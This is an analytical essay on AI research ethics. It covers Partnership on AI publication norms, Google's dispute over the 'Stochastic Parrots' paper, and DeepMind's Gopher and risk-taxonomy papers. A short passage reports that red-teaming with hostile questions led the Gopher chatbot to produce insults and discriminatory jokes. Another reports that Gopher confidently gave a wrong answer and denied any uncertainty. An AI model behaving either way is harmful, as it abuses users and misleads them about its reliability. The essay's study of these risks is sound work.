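The Partnership on AI recommended that researchers report what their work contributes, why they did it, what its consequences might be, and how much computing power it used. Reporting computing power helps others estimate who could afford to copy a dangerous model, a question that was central to OpenAI's delay of GPT-2. The Partnership also recommended that researchers regularly discuss consequences with colleagues during the project, not just before publication. To avoid the generic paragraphs that filled many NeurIPS statements, it suggested that authors cite existing work on familiar risks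 and write about what their own advance adds. The length would depend on the advance, from perhaps two sentences for a small improvement to much more for a breakthrough.

The Partnership on AI recommended that leaders of research groups review possible harms while a project is still an idea, and commend staff who find them. This recommendation comes closest to responsible innovation, because a team can still change its plans at that stage. The Partnership knew of companies that ran internal reviews, but those companies rarely published the details, so outsiders often could not tell when the reviews took place or whether they covered effects on society. The Partnership also raised the idea that industry authors should disclose any edits their company had made to a paper.

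Many machine learning researchers already supported review before publication. *Ethics and Governance of Artificial Intelligence* (2021), a survey of these researchers, asked whether research institutions, including companies, should practise it. Of the 373 people who answered, 223 (60%) agreed, 76 of them strongly, while 126 disagreed and 24 did not know. Those who agreed with the principle could still differ over who should do the reviewing and whether reviewers could stop a paper. Respondents also strongly supported openness. When 161 of them rated how firmly researchers should be expected to share a detailed description of their methods, the average was close to "it must be shared every time".

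The Partnership proposed that conferences separate two judgements. Ordinary reviewers would assess how seriously the authors had thought about consequences, much as they assess whether authors know the earlier literature. A different panel, of experts from several disciplines, would decide whether a paper was too risky to publish in full, and could ask for cuts, a staged release or restricted access to code. The panel should not rely only on the dangers the authors had listed, because then the most candid authors would be the most likely to have their papers restricted.

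The Partnership acknowledged that its advice might backfire. Companies could write at length about minor problems to distract from risks in their core business, and a list of misuses could give criminals ideas. A thorough-looking review might also persuade people that they had found every danger when they had missed a serious one. These objections apply equally to the longer reports that AI companies later published. The Partnership offered its recommendations as a basis for discussion, and compliance was voluntary. Conferences could require researchers to follow the parts about papers, and employers could require their staff to go through internal review, but nobody could require employers to set up that review.

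### The joint principles of 2022

By 2022 several companies were selling access to language models, and a company could launch a product without submitting a paper. On 2 June 2022, Cohere, OpenAI and AI21 Labs published a joint statement, *Best practices for deploying language models*. They called it preliminary, and it set out three main principles.

The first was to prohibit misuse by publishing rules for customers and enforcing them through measures such as content filters, limits on use and monitoring. Developers should also reduce unintentional harm by testing their models, working on bias in the training data and documenting known weaknesses. Finally, they should work with others by hiring people from varied backgrounds, publishing what they learn about safety and misuse, and treating the workers who label data or review outputs with respect.

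AI21 Labs' *Best practices for deploying language models*, the company's copy of the statement, explains that the principles came from experience with APIs, though the three companies hoped they would be useful for other forms of release. The principles reflect that experience, since filters and bans work only while the model stays on the company's own servers. CSET, the Georgetown policy centre, supported the statement.

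Each company could cut off a customer who broke its rules, but the statement gave customers, researchers and the other signatories no way to penalise a company that ignored the principles. The companies also promised to publish lessons about safety and misuse but did not agree on what they had to report, so each could still choose which of its failures to disclose.

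## Google and the "Stochastic Parrots" paper, 2020–2021

In November 2020, Megan Kacholia, a Google executive, told Timnit Gebru to withdraw a paper on the risks of large language models or remove the names of its Google authors. Gebru and Margaret Mitchell led the company's Ethical AI team. By the end of February 2021, neither woman worked at Google.

Gebru and Mitchell's Ethical AI team had influenced Google's products before. *What Really Happened When Google Ousted Timnit Gebru* (Simonite, 2021) recounts that the team noticed Gmail's suggested replies defaulted to "he" when a message mentioned an engineer, and the product's developers stopped using gendered pronouns in the suggestions. Mitchell, Gebru and seven collaborators introduced model cards in 2019. But in September 2020, when 40 Google employees met to discuss the future of large language models, nobody invited the Ethical AI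 team. That month Gebru contacted Emily Bender, a linguist at the University of Washington, and they began a paper with five others. Five of the seven authors worked at Google.

### The costs of ever larger models

Bender, Gebru and colleagues published *On the Dangers of Stochastic Parrots* at a conference in March 2021. They surveyed existing research, reported no new experiments, and asked whether developers had thought enough about the risks of making models bigger. Google's BERT had 340 million weights, and its Switch-C, which came out in early 2021, had 1.57 trillion.

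Bender and colleagues first objected to the energy and money needed to train large language models. They cited an estimate by Strubell and colleagues that training one model, including an automated search for the best design, emitted 284 tonnes of carbon dioxide, compared with about five tonnes a year for an average person. They also thought it unfair that climate change harms people facing rising seas in the Maldives and floods in Sudan when nobody was building comparable models for Dhivehi or Sudanese Arabic.

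Developers were also collecting more text than they could examine. Even a huge sample of the internet may not represent everyone. OpenAI had gathered GPT-2's training data by following links from Reddit, and a 2016 survey found that 67% of Reddit's American users were men and 64% were aged 18 to 29. Filtering can narrow the sample further. To clean the dataset used for Switch-C, its developers discarded every page containing any of about 400 banned words, most of them related to sex. This probably also removed pages written by and for gay and transgender people. Bender and colleagues use the term "documentation debt" for a dataset that is undocumented and too large to document afterwards.

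Models learn the prejudices in such text. BERT, for instance, linked phrases about people with disabilities to more negative words. Testing can reveal some of these biases, but the tester has to know in advance which groups to check, and most studies started from categories protected under American law. The tests in OpenAI's impact statement for GPT-3, for example, covered gender, race and religion, so they could not have revealed a bias against disabled people.

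The paper's title comes from its description of a language model as a "stochastic parrot", where stochastic means governed by probability. Bender and colleagues wrote that a model joins sequences of words according to how they combine in its training data, "without any reference to meaning". Readers supply the meaning themselves, because they are used to text that somebody wrote with an intention. As an example of the danger, the paper gives the case of a Palestinian man whom Israeli police arrested after he posted "good morning" in Arabic on Facebook and the site's software translated it into Hebrew as "attack them".

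The claim that language models understand nothing has become harder to defend as the models have improved. It rested partly on the theoretical argument that training text contains only the form of language, not its meaning. The paper's practical warning about fluent errors does not depend on that argument, because a fluent mistranslation can mislead the police even if the software translates other sentences well.

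### What they recommended first

Bender and colleagues wanted researchers to weigh the environmental and financial costs before choosing a project, budget for documentation at the start, and collect only as much data as they could document. They also recommended a "pre-mortem", in which a team imagines that its project has failed and works backwards to possible causes. They said developers should identify the people a model would affect, including those who never use it, and work with them on the design. They wanted all this to happen before researchers became too committed to their ideas to change course.

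These recommendations come close to the four demands of responsible innovation. Unlike the GPT-3 impact statement, they apply before training. They are less useful for deciding when to stop. "Stochastic Parrots" is subtitled "Can Language Models Be Too Big?" but sets no limit on size, energy or cost.

"Stochastic Parrots" also said much more about harms than benefits. It did discuss automatic captions for deaf people, which better language models might improve, but suggested looking for other ways to get the same benefit. Bender told MIT Technology Review that it was particularly important to ask about the downsides because the benefits were "so obvious" (*We read the paper that forced Timnit Gebru out of Google*, 2020).

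### The order to withdraw

Gebru told Jeff Dean, the head of Google's research division, that she was drafting the paper, and he replied that he "would definitely learn from reading it". She told public relations and policy staff about it before it was written, and sent the draft to more than 30 researchers for comments. The paper went to internal review on 7 October and received approval a day later, according to Vice.

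About six weeks later, Kacholia gave Gebru a week to withdraw the paper or remove the names. By Gebru's account, Kacholia said that product leaders and others inside Google had found the work unacceptable. Gebru's manager, Samy Bengio, received a document listing the objections, with instructions to read it to her but not send it. According to her notes, it contained no specific suggestions for edits. The objections were that the paper treated some topics "casually" and was too bleak, and that Google had designed its own uses of language models to avoid the problems described. Gebru wrote a six-page response asking how she could revise the paper.

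On 1 December Gebru offered to take her name off the paper if Google told her who had reviewed it and how, and set up a more transparent process for later research. Otherwise she would leave after making sure her team could cope. The same day she wrote to an internal mailing list for women, accusing Google of "silencing marginalized voices" and urging colleagues to stop writing documents about diversity because nobody acted on them. Kacholia rejected the offer the next day. She wrote that the end of Gebru's employment "should happen faster than your email reflects" and criticised the message to the mailing list as unfit for a manager.

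Google says Gebru resigned, while she says she was fired. Both agree that she set conditions for staying and that Google refused them. She had proposed to leave after a handover, but Google made her departure immediate. Dean's email to staff described her conditions without mentioning that she had offered to remove her name from the paper.

Mitchell publicly defended Gebru. She also wrote a program to search her work email for notes she had kept on incidents she considered discriminatory. Google suspended her in January 2021 and told Fortune (2021) that its inquiry was part of "standard procedures". It dismissed her on 19 February for breaking its code of conduct and security policies, including by removing confidential documents. Mitchell said she had acted to raise concerns about racism, sexism and Gebru's dismissal. Her case is weaker evidence than Gebru's that Google punished research,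 because the company had a separate reason for dismissing her. However, she had been gathering the notes in response to Gebru's departure.

The published paper lists four authors, one under the name "Shmargaret Shmitchell". According to its acknowledgements, some of the seven authors had to remove their names on their employer's orders.

Simonite could not establish who at Google decided to stop the paper, or why. Gebru had criticised the company's treatment of women and Black employees for years, and some people suspected a rivalry with other ethics teams that worked more closely with product developers. The dispute alone therefore does not prove that Google acted because of the paper's claims about language models.

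### Google's objections

Dean gave his reasons in the email to staff, which Platformer published in *The withering email that got an ethical AI researcher fired at Google*. He wrote that the authors had shared the paper only a day before the conference deadline, although Google required two weeks for review. He also wrote that they had ignored research on making large models more efficient and reducing their biases.

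The authors had broken Google's two-week rule, but Gebru's team replied that Google applied it "unevenly and discriminatorily". An internal analysis seen by The Verge (2020) found that 41% of approvals came after the deadline.

The complaint about missing research was partly wrong. The draft had 128 references, including several on making language models more efficient and measuring their biases, and "Stochastic Parrots" argued that these efforts were not enough. Bender said she was open to adding other references. Nicolas Le Roux, another Google researcher, wrote that the company had always checked his submissions for sensitive material, "never for the quality of the literature review". Missing references would normally lead to a revision, and the conference's reviewers accepted the paper.

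Dean had a stronger point about the energy figures. At a staff meeting in February, he objected to citing data that were "off by close to a factor of a hundred", according to Reuters' *Google to alter how it reviews research, recording reveals* (2021). *Carbon Emissions and Large Neural Network Training* (Patterson, Gonzalez and colleagues, 2021), which Dean co-authored, explained the error that April. Strubell and colleagues had assumed that Google tested each candidate design on the full task, but Google had used a much smaller task. Google's search for a design had emitted about 3.2 tonnes of carbon dioxide, not 284, so the estimate was 88 times too high.

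The published version of "Stochastic Parrots" still used the 284-tonne estimate. Correcting that figure does not remove the concern about large models. Patterson and colleagues estimated that training GPT-3 had produced 552 tonnes, almost twice the disputed figure and about three times the emissions of a passenger jet's round trip between San Francisco and New York. They also found that energy use depends heavily on a model's design. Google's GShard had more than three times as many weights as GPT-3 but used about a fiftieth of the energy, because it activated a small part of the model at a time. Dean was right that the paper needed better figures, and Google was in the best position to supply them. It could have given the authors its measurements in November and asked for a correction.

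### The review of "sensitive topics"

The clearest evidence about Google's control of its research concerns other papers. According to three employees, in June 2020 the company added a check to its ordinary review for problems such as trade secrets. Researchers had to consult legal, policy and public relations staff before studying certain subjects. Reuters reported in *Google Adds Extra Scrutiny of Its Scientists’ Research on ‘Sensitive Topics’* (2020) that the dozens of subjects included China, the oil industry, COVID-19, religion and bias in Google's own services.

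Reuters described three papers that changed during review:

| Subject | Before | After |
|---|---|---|
| Systems that recommend content | Concerns about disinformation, discrimination and political polarisation, with a mention of Google's YouTube | A statement that such systems can promote accurate information, fairness and diversity, with no Google products named |
| Understanding a foreign language | A reference to mistakes made by Google Translate | A softer reference, with a separate sentence about correcting inaccurate translations |
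| Language models that reproduce private or copyrighted text from their training data | A discussion of possible breaches of copyright and European privacy law | No discussion of those legal risks |

A senior manager had told the researchers who wrote the first paper to "take great care to strike a positive tone", adding that they should not hide from the real challenges. The changes went beyond tone, however. The final version states that recommendation systems can promote fairness but omits the researchers' concern that they could undermine it.

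Nicholas Carlini, a co-author of the third paper, complained to hundreds of colleagues in February 2021 that company lawyers had made "deeply insidious" edits. He wrote that the lawyers had changed "concerns" to "considerations" and "dangers" to "risks", and had required him and his co-authors to remove references to Google's technology. Google denied trying to control the tone and said that its lawyers had corrected legal terms. That could explain deleting a legal term such as "breach", but it hardly explains replacing "concerns".

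Reuters could not determine whether "Stochastic Parrots" had gone through this review. But the three papers show that Google's reviewers protected secrets and also changed findings and wording, in cases where no author was in a public dispute with the company.

### What Google changed

Dean admitted at the February meeting that the sensitive-topics review "is and was confusing". He asked Zoubin Ghahramani, a senior research director, to clarify the rules, and Ghahramani told staff that Google had to get used to the discomfort of self-critical research. Google began testing a questionnaire to identify risky projects early, and managers said most papers would need no extra vetting. Google also put Marian Croak, an executive who had shown interest in Gebru's paper, in charge of its ethics teams.

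Google's *2021 AI Principles Progress Update* (2021) states that the company made its research review more consistent and transparent after "a prominent researcher left". It does not specify whether authors would now learn who had reviewed their work, as Gebru had requested. A Google source told Simonite that research on sensitive or commercial subjects would need more input from lawyers and product teams. Clearer rules might prevent another sudden order to withdraw a paper, but this change gave more influence to staff with a commercial interest in the findings.

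The update also reported that a council of senior executives had considered large language models in 2021. The council ruled that research could continue cautiously, but that Google should not launch any such model without a full review under its AI principles. The review gave Google a formal opportunity to stop a launch. OpenAI had described no such opportunity in its impact statement for GPT-3. However, the council consisted of Google's own product, research and business leaders, so people responsible for the company's success still made the decision.

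### Does every employer review publications?

Google's defenders can fairly reply that employers commonly check what their staff publish, since a company has to protect trade secrets and personal data and may not want its name on a paper it considers inaccurate. Dean wrote that Google had approved dozens of papers by Gebru and her Google co-authors. The order to remove names would also have let Bender publish the same arguments without Google's endorsement. The paper was published, and VentureBeat noted that researchers at DeepMind, Google's sister company, cited it within weeks. DeepMind researchers cited it again that December in their study of language-model risks.

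This reply justifies some kinds of review, but not all. A check for confidential information does not affect a paper's conclusions. But when product leaders can block a paper for being too bleak, and its authors cannot read the objections, the company is choosing which conclusions to publish under its name.

Such choices also affect what readers learn from the papers that do appear. Suppose a company's researchers finish 20 studies, ten of which find a serious problem, and the company blocks five of those ten. Readers see 15 papers, and only a third of them report a serious problem, although half the studies found one. The published papers would give the wrong overall impression even if each one were accurate. Reuters reported that, by Dean's count, Google's researchers had published more than 200 papers on responsible AI in a year. That is evidence of a large research programme, but readers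 cannot tell from the number what the company's reviewers removed or stopped.

Simonite points out that independent experts are sceptical of pollution research funded by chemical or mining companies. If Google's review was ordinary corporate practice, its ethics papers deserve the same scepticism. Mitchell had seen this problem while trying to save the paper, and told executives that publishing it would strengthen the argument that Google could police itself.

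Google's published research can still have value despite this, and the Ethical AI team's changes to real products suggest that the company's ethics work was more than ethics washing. Patterson and colleagues may still be right about energy use, and outsiders can check the measurements and formulas they published. Readers have more reason to doubt a Google paper that reports a small risk and gives them no way to test that claim, because they cannot know whether a less reassuring paper would have passed review. In April 2021 several founding editors of a new AI ethics journal proposed that industry researchers disclose who had vetted their work and how. Disclosure would let readers see when lawyers or product managers had helped shape a published paper, though companies could still block other papers.

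## Gopher, 2021: a capability paper and an ethics paper on the same day

On 8 December 2021 DeepMind, Google's sister company in London, published three papers on language models. One described a new, more capable model called Gopher, another classified the ethical and social risks of language models, and the third described a smaller and cheaper design called RETRO. *Language modelling at scale* (Rae, Irving and Weidinger, 2021) presented all three as the work of teams from different disciplines. The risk paper covered many of the same dangers as "Stochastic Parrots", which had been the subject of a dispute a year earlier.

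### Gopher and RETRO

Gopher has 280 billion parameters, compared with 175 billion for GPT-3. DeepMind also trained five smaller models on the same data, the smallest with 44 million parameters, to see what size alone changed. *Scaling Language Models* (Rae, Borgeaud and colleagues, 2021) reports the models' results on 152 tasks. Published results from other language models were available for 124 of these tasks, and Gopher beat the best of those results on 100.

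Gopher improved most on tests of knowledge and reading. It scored 71.6% on a reading test from high-school English exams, up from 47.9% for the previous best language model. It answered 60% of questions correctly across 57 academic and professional subjects, compared with 43.9% for GPT-3 and an estimated 89.8% for human experts. In September 2021, a group of forecasters had expected models to reach 60% between June 2022 and June 2023. Increasing the model's size helped much less with mathematics and logic.

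DeepMind published a long technical paper on Gopher but did not release the model, its training text or the software that had cleaned the text. Gopher's model card, a format that Mitchell and Gebru had helped to introduce at Google, lists DeepMind researchers as the intended users and rules out public access. Kahn (2021), in *DeepMind debuts massive language A.I. that approaches human-level reading comprehension*, an article in Fortune, reported that DeepMind had no plans to commercialise Gopher. "That's not the focus right now," DeepMind's vice president of research, Koray Kavukcuoglu, told him, which left open the possibility of commercialising it later.

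*Improving language models by retrieving from trillions of tokens* (Borgeaud, Mensch and colleagues, 2021) describes RETRO, a language model that searches a database of text to help it make predictions. RETRO divides text into chunks of 64 tokens, which are words or pieces of words. For each chunk, it finds similar passages in a database of up to 2 trillion tokens and uses them, along with the text that followed each passage in the original document, to predict the next chunk. A model that can look up information needs to store less in its weights. RETRO matched GPT-3 on a large collection of test texts with 25 times fewer parameters, although some of its advantage came from copying passages when the test texts overlapped with the database.

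### Twenty-one risks

Weidinger, Mellor and colleagues (2021), in *Ethical and social risks of harm from Language Models*, identified 21 risks in six areas, drawing on computer science, linguistics, social science, news reports and their own experience. They illustrated most of the risks with invented exchanges. In one, a user reports a sudden headache, faintness and double vision and asks whether their health is at risk. The model suggests a hangover, although these are symptoms of an aneurysm. They marked each risk as "observed" if researchers had already documented it, or "anticipated" if its likelihood had not yet been established.

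| Area | How the harm arises | Observed | Anticipated |
|---|---|---|---|
| Discrimination, exclusion and toxicity | The model reproduces unjust or abusive language from its training data | Stereotypes; norms that exclude some people; toxic language; weaker performance for some groups | None |
| Information hazards | The model reveals or works out true but sensitive information | Leaks of private data | Correct guesses about private traits; disclosure of other secrets |
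| Misinformation | The model produces false or poor information | False beliefs; material harm, such as from bad medical advice; encouragement to act unethically or illegally | None |
| Malicious uses | People use the model to cause harm | None | Disinformation; fraud and manipulation; malicious code; surveillance and censorship |
| Human–computer interaction | People trust a conversational model too much or treat it as human | Stereotypes in the design, such as assistants that are female by default | Overreliance; exploitation of users' trust |
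| Automation, access and environment | Widespread use distributes costs and benefits unequally | Environmental cost of running models; unequal access | Greater inequality and worse jobs; damage to creative work |

This comes to 11 observed risks and 10 anticipated ones. The distinction is useful because a documented harm needs a remedy, while an anticipated one may first need research. But the evidence does not always fit the label. Weidinger and colleagues marked encouragement to act unethically as observed, but their evidence was that GPT-3 did little better than chance at matching virtues such as honesty to descriptions of actions, and they cited nobody who had followed a model's bad advice. They marked disinformation as anticipated, though they described a student whose GPT-3 blog post, with little or no human editing, reached the top of the technology site Hacker News. A lab that used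 the labels to rank urgency could set the wrong priorities.

The paper is better on why harms occur. Language models learn which sentences are likely, and likely sentences may be false. Weidinger and colleagues give the example of a model trained only on true statements, such as "Leila owns a car" and "Max owns a cat", which may still assign a fairly high probability to "Leila owns a cat". Making the model more accurate does not necessarily make it safer. People may rely heavily on a system that is right 99% of the time and fail to notice its mistakes, whereas they would soon learn to distrust one that is right half the time.

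Weidinger and colleagues traced the risks to six sources: the choice of training data, the model's tendency to reveal that data, the training objective, the computing power used, users' purposes, and the ability of different groups to benefit from the model. Possible remedies included regulation, better datasets, limited release, changes to product design and a different direction for research. They warned that the source of a risk is not always the best place to tackle it, and that fixing one problem can worsen another. For instance, software that detects toxic language is more likely to wrongly flag text by people from marginalised groups.

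DeepMind promoted RETRO as a way to reduce the energy used in training. Weidinger and colleagues warned that more efficient training may lead labs to build larger models and use as much energy as before, or more. RETRO could therefore reduce the energy needed to train one model without reducing DeepMind's total energy use.

They believed there were "feasible paths to mitigation" for every risk on the list, which was optimistic, since they also wrote that many remedies needed further research. They assigned much of the responsibility to the labs, arguing that few others had the access, skill and computing power to assess large models. This is a good reason for labs to study risks, but an equally good reason to give outside researchers access, which DeepMind did not do for Gopher when it published the papers.

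### Leaked private data, from cause to remedy

Leakage of private data is one of the best-documented risks on the list. A model trained to predict text can memorise passages and later repeat them. Weidinger and colleagues cite a paper by Carlini and colleagues, from which Google's reviewers had removed a discussion of legal risks. Carlini and colleagues estimated that at least 0.1% of their GPT-2 samples were word-for-word copies of training text, some of which included personal details. A model can do this without being tricked into it, and larger models memorise more.

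For example, Lee Luda, a chatbot made by the South Korean company Scatter Lab, output names, addresses and bank account numbers from its training data. The company had also uploaded a model to the code-sharing site GitHub with data that exposed personal information. Users brought a class action, and the company was later fined for collecting their data without consent.

Weidinger and colleagues list leaking private information and correctly guessing it as separate risks, because removing a person's data from the training set can prevent a leak but not a correct guess. A model may infer somebody's religion or sexuality from patterns in other people's writing, even if it has never processed a word about that person.

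Developers can try to prevent leaks at three stages. Before training, they can remove personal information from the text. During training, they can use differential privacy, a technique that limits how much any single item can influence the weights, usually by adding random noise. After training, they can restrict who uses the model and for what. Weidinger and colleagues acknowledged that the first two measures might be impractical for text collected from across the web.

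Rae and colleagues included privacy leaks among the harms that developers can tackle during initial training. But the largest model they could cite that was trained from scratch with differential privacy had 340 million parameters, and Gopher is more than 800 times that size. In Gopher's model card, they acknowledged that the training data probably contains personal information. In the datasheet for the same data, a standard questionnaire about how a dataset was made, they answered "No" to whether any of it might be considered confidential. Both statements can be true only if personal details on the public web do not count as confidential. Weidinger and colleagues had explained that this is a poor assumption because other people may have posted the details without permission.

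Borgeaud and colleagues wrote that RETRO can make privacy leaks worse, because a model with access to its training text can copy private passages directly. Its operator can delete a passage from the database so that the model can no longer retrieve it. Deletion does not remove what the model's weights have memorised, and Borgeaud and colleagues again suggested differential privacy for that problem. DeepMind had explained the risk of leaks well, but the measurements listed on Gopher's model card include no test for it.

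### What DeepMind measured

By a strict count, DeepMind measured three of the 21 risks directly on Gopher: toxic language, stereotypes and weaker performance for some groups. Its tests of factual accuracy are indirect evidence about a fourth, false information. That leaves 17, including seven that Weidinger and colleagues had marked as observed. No laboratory test could have measured some of the 17, such as the effect on jobs, but others, such as leaks of training data, were testable in 2021, as the research on GPT-2 had shown.

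To measure toxicity, Rae and colleagues gave the models about 10,000 opening sentences from the web and generated 25 continuations of each. An automatic classifier scored every continuation from 0 to 1, and they counted 0.5 or more as toxic. After a toxic opening, Gopher produced at least one toxic continuation 89% of the time. It did so 38% of the time after a harmless opening, and 15% of the time in sets of 25 texts written with no opening. The corresponding figures for GPT-2 were 92%, 48% and 42%. Within the Gopher family, continuations of toxic openings tended to become more toxic as model size increased to about 7 billion parameters, then levelled off.

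The choice of training data probably mattered more than model size. DeepMind trained a 1.4-billion-parameter model on C4, a web dataset filtered with a list of banned words, and it was less toxic than a model of the same size trained on Gopher's data. Bender and colleagues had criticised C4's list out of concern for minorities, and DeepMind had avoided such lists for the same reason. Gopher's data may therefore have been fairer in one respect but more toxic, the kind of conflict Weidinger and colleagues had warned about.

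DeepMind also tested Gopher as a chatbot, with instructions to be respectful and polite. With these instructions, toxicity no longer rose with model size. But when Perez and colleagues deliberately attacked the chatbot with hostile questions written by Gopher itself, it responded with insults and discriminatory jokes. It sometimes mentioned the rule against a behaviour just before breaking it.

For gender stereotypes, the researchers gave the model phrases such as "The carpenter was a" and compared the probabilities of 12 female words and 12 male words. They defined the bias of an occupation as:

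bias = log (total probability of the female words ÷ total probability of the male words)

A score of zero means male and female words are equally likely, a positive score leans towards women, and a negative one leans towards men. Of 76 occupations, about a third leaned towards women, most strongly dietitian and receptionist, and the rest towards men, most strongly carpenter and sheriff. The average score was 0.52 for the first group and −0.74 for the second. If the logarithms are natural, −0.74 means male words were about twice as likely as female ones. Bias did not consistently rise or fall with model size. Changing "was" to "is" in the phrase altered the trend, so a lab could make its model look more or less biased by choosing a different verb.

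A separate test measured how positively Gopher wrote about different countries, races, religions and occupations. The model wrote more negatively about the Middle Eastern countries in the test than about countries such as Iceland, and associated Syria with words like "flee" and "escape". Rae and colleagues noted that forcing equal scores could erase historical context, which is a fair reason not to treat every difference as a fault. The tests left out disabled people, as OpenAI's tests of GPT-3 had, and the researchers did not study combinations such as race and gender.

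The dialect results were easier to interpret. Every model in the family was worse at predicting tweets in African American English than at predicting tweets in English associated with white Americans. Larger models improved at both by roughly the same proportion, so the gap remained, which was evidence that a bigger model would not remove it.

The results on truthfulness were mixed. On a set of questions designed to elicit common misconceptions, larger models in the Gopher family did better than smaller ones, whereas in several earlier families they had done worse. Given ten examples, Gopher chose the right answer 43.7% of the time. In another test, it was fairly good at telling true claims from false ones, but larger models were no better at distinguishing false claims from those they lacked the information to judge. As a chatbot, Gopher confidently named Naomi Osaka as the winner of the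 2021 US Open women's tennis title, which Emma Raducanu won, and then denied any uncertainty about its answers. DeepMind had trained Gopher in 2020, so its training data could not have included the result, and its answer should have acknowledged that.

Such tests measure how often a model is wrong, but not whether people believe it. DeepMind acknowledged in *Language modelling at scale* that existing tests were inadequate for cases in which a model produces misinformation and people trust it.

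### What the risk analysis left out

Weidinger and colleagues acknowledged that their paper did not discuss the benefits of language models or attempt a full ethical evaluation, which they said would have to weigh benefits against risks. They also left out models that combine language with images or robotics, risks that depend on specific applications, and risks from capabilities several years away, including superintelligence.

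The ethics paper concentrates on the harms of operating a model and mostly sets aside the harms of training one, such as data labelers' working conditions, the hardware supply chain, and carbon emissions. Training was the one activity DeepMind had already completed with Gopher. The Gopher paper fills part of this gap by estimating that training emitted 380 tonnes of carbon dioxide, about a third less than training GPT-3. The estimate covers only the training of the largest model, and does not include hardware manufacture or working conditions.

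Together, the papers are unbalanced because they describe a distant benefit of language models without a matching account of the distant risks. Rae and colleagues justified Gopher partly on the grounds that language models could help control much more advanced AI. Weidinger and colleagues left the dangers of such AI to other research, including work by their colleague Zac Kenton.

### Too late to affect training

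Weidinger and colleagues began their report in autumn 2020 and finished it in summer 2021. DeepMind collected much of Gopher's web data in November 2020 and trained the model for 920 hours (about 38 days) in November and December. The finished risk analysis therefore came roughly half a year after the model and could not have affected the decision to build it.

Early drafts of the risk report, or conversations about it, might have influenced Gopher. All 23 authors of the risk report worked at DeepMind, and 11 of them also co-wrote the Gopher paper. Some ethical concerns do seem to have influenced the data. DeepMind decided not to select "good" web pages by their resemblance to Wikipedia or to pages popular on Reddit, because this might remove some dialects. But the datasheet's answer to whether any ethical review took place during data collection is "No." When an ethics analysis reaches a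 project through shared staff, it depends on those people having the time and standing to object, and outsiders have no record of whether they did.

The analysis could still have affected what DeepMind did with the model. The company waited a year before announcing Gopher, and the risk report was ready for the last few months of that year. The report suggested limited release as one remedy, and Gopher's model card warns against using the model in applications without further work on safety and fairness. DeepMind's decision to keep Gopher private is consistent with both. However, neither paper specifies a result that would have made the company delay or cancel publication. Weidinger and colleagues left the question of when a model is "safe enough" to future research, and wanted a broad range of people to help answer it.

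Those people did not take part in the 2021 analysis. Weidinger and colleagues wrote that responsible innovation requires a dialogue with affected communities and the public, and described this as future work. They thanked Shane Legg, a DeepMind founder, and Jack Rae, the first author of the Gopher paper, among others, for comments on drafts. These readers could correct technical errors, but they also had an interest in the model's success.

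### DeepMind's case for building Gopher

Iason Gabriel, an ethics researcher at DeepMind, told Kahn that research on language models could "unlock a range of beneficial uses, if done in a responsible way", and that the company took responsible innovation seriously. Laura Weidinger told Kahn that finding all the potential problems took people with different kinds of expertise.

Rae and colleagues gave a more specific reason, calling the development of safe AI "a central motivation of our work". People need to explain to machines what they want, including in subtle cases, and machines need to explain what they are doing. Some proposals for supervising advanced AI depend on language even more. In one, called debate, two AI systems argue opposite sides of a question too hard for a human judge to settle alone. Researchers cannot properly test such a method on a model that can't follow an argument.

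They then argued that developers can deal with many harms after initial training. Companies rarely retrain large models because it is so expensive, but they can adjust a finished model quickly. The right behaviour also depends on the use: a translation program may need to preserve an insult that a chatbot should never produce. And a model that has learned from abusive text is better at recognising it. Gopher's results supported this last point, since the larger models in the family were better at detecting toxic comments. However, Gopher was also biased towards marking text about Muslims as toxic.

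Rae and colleagues admitted that this was an empirical claim that might turn out to be false. If later adjustments fail, the mistakes remain until somebody trains a new model. Their argument is most convincing for toxicity and least convincing for privacy leaks and weaker performance in some languages, which they themselves thought developers could address in training. Yet Gopher's training data probably contained personal information, and 99% of the text was in English. DeepMind had begun to address the language problem by the time it trained RETRO, which used text in ten languages.

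The safety argument also justifies giving safety researchers access to a capable model, but not making that model larger than GPT-3 or limiting its use to DeepMind's researchers. In DeepMind's favour, studying a family of six models produced knowledge about size and bias that nobody could have obtained from GPT-3's API alone. Keeping the model private also prevented outsiders from using it for fraud or propaganda, so several of the 21 risks hardly applied to Gopher in 2021, though they would apply to any product that DeepMind or Google later built with the same methods.

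Weidinger and colleagues cited Stilgoe, Owen and Macnaghten, and wrote that responsible innovation involves assessing potential benefits as well as risks. Their report was incomplete by that definition, which they acknowledged by calling it a first step. It met the framework's requirement for anticipation much better than its other three requirements. It did not examine DeepMind's reasons for building larger models, consult the people affected, or give anyone the means to change the plan.

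### Did DeepMind "inoculate itself"?

Critics had already called on technology companies to stop building very large language models. Kahn wrote that DeepMind "tried to inoculate itself against this criticism" by publishing the ethics paper with Gopher. He offered no evidence about the company's motives, so this is his interpretation of the papers' timing and content.

The dates count against the harshest version of this criticism, that DeepMind wrote the risk report for publicity. Its researchers started the report more than a year before the launch and filled it with problems that the company could not solve. The dates count less against the milder version, that DeepMind timed the release for publicity. The company had finished the report by the end of the summer but published it in December, on the day when journalists were writing about Gopher. The effect shows in Kahn's article, which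 mentions the calls to stop but quotes only four DeepMind researchers.

The critics had asked whether companies should build these models at all. Weidinger and colleagues instead classified what could go wrong and suggested remedies. They described one project that its developers abandoned, a recruitment tool that discriminated against women because of the company's past hiring, and mentioned the option of not building models where suitable data does not exist. But they did not consider whether that reasoning might apply to a general language model trained on text that nobody could fully inspect.

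Kahn's news report, written on the day of the launch, does not quote any outside assessment of the ethics paper, so it is not evidence that outsiders approved of it. Outsiders could dispute the list of risks, but without access to Gopher they could not check DeepMind's measurements or test the model for other faults. Solaiman later placed Gopher at the fully closed end of her gradient of release.

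In March 2022, Hoffmann and colleagues at DeepMind reported in *Training Compute-Optimal Large Language Models* that a model called Chinchilla outperformed Gopher for the same amount of computing power. Chinchilla had a quarter of Gopher's parameters and more than four times as much training text. A smaller model also costs less to run. Bender and colleagues had asked whether language models could be too big, and these results showed that Gopher was, on technical grounds alone.

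### What came of the risk analysis

Other researchers used the classification, whatever DeepMind's motives were. Weidinger and colleagues presented a revised version, *Taxonomy of Risks Posed by Language Models*, in 2022 at the conference that had published "Stochastic Parrots". In *Do-Not-Answer* (2023), Wang and colleagues expanded it into a set of 939 requests that a responsible model should refuse, which let people test models that DeepMind had never seen. Publishing an ethics analysis has this benefit whether or not the analysis changes the original product.

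DeepMind also returned to the gap it had identified in its tests. In *Sociotechnical Safety Evaluation of Generative AI Systems* (2023), Weidinger, Rauh and colleagues argued that developers should evaluate a system at three levels: what the model can do, what happens when people use it, and how it affects society. They found that most existing tests covered only the first level. By this standard, nearly all of DeepMind's measurements of Gopher were also limited to the first level.

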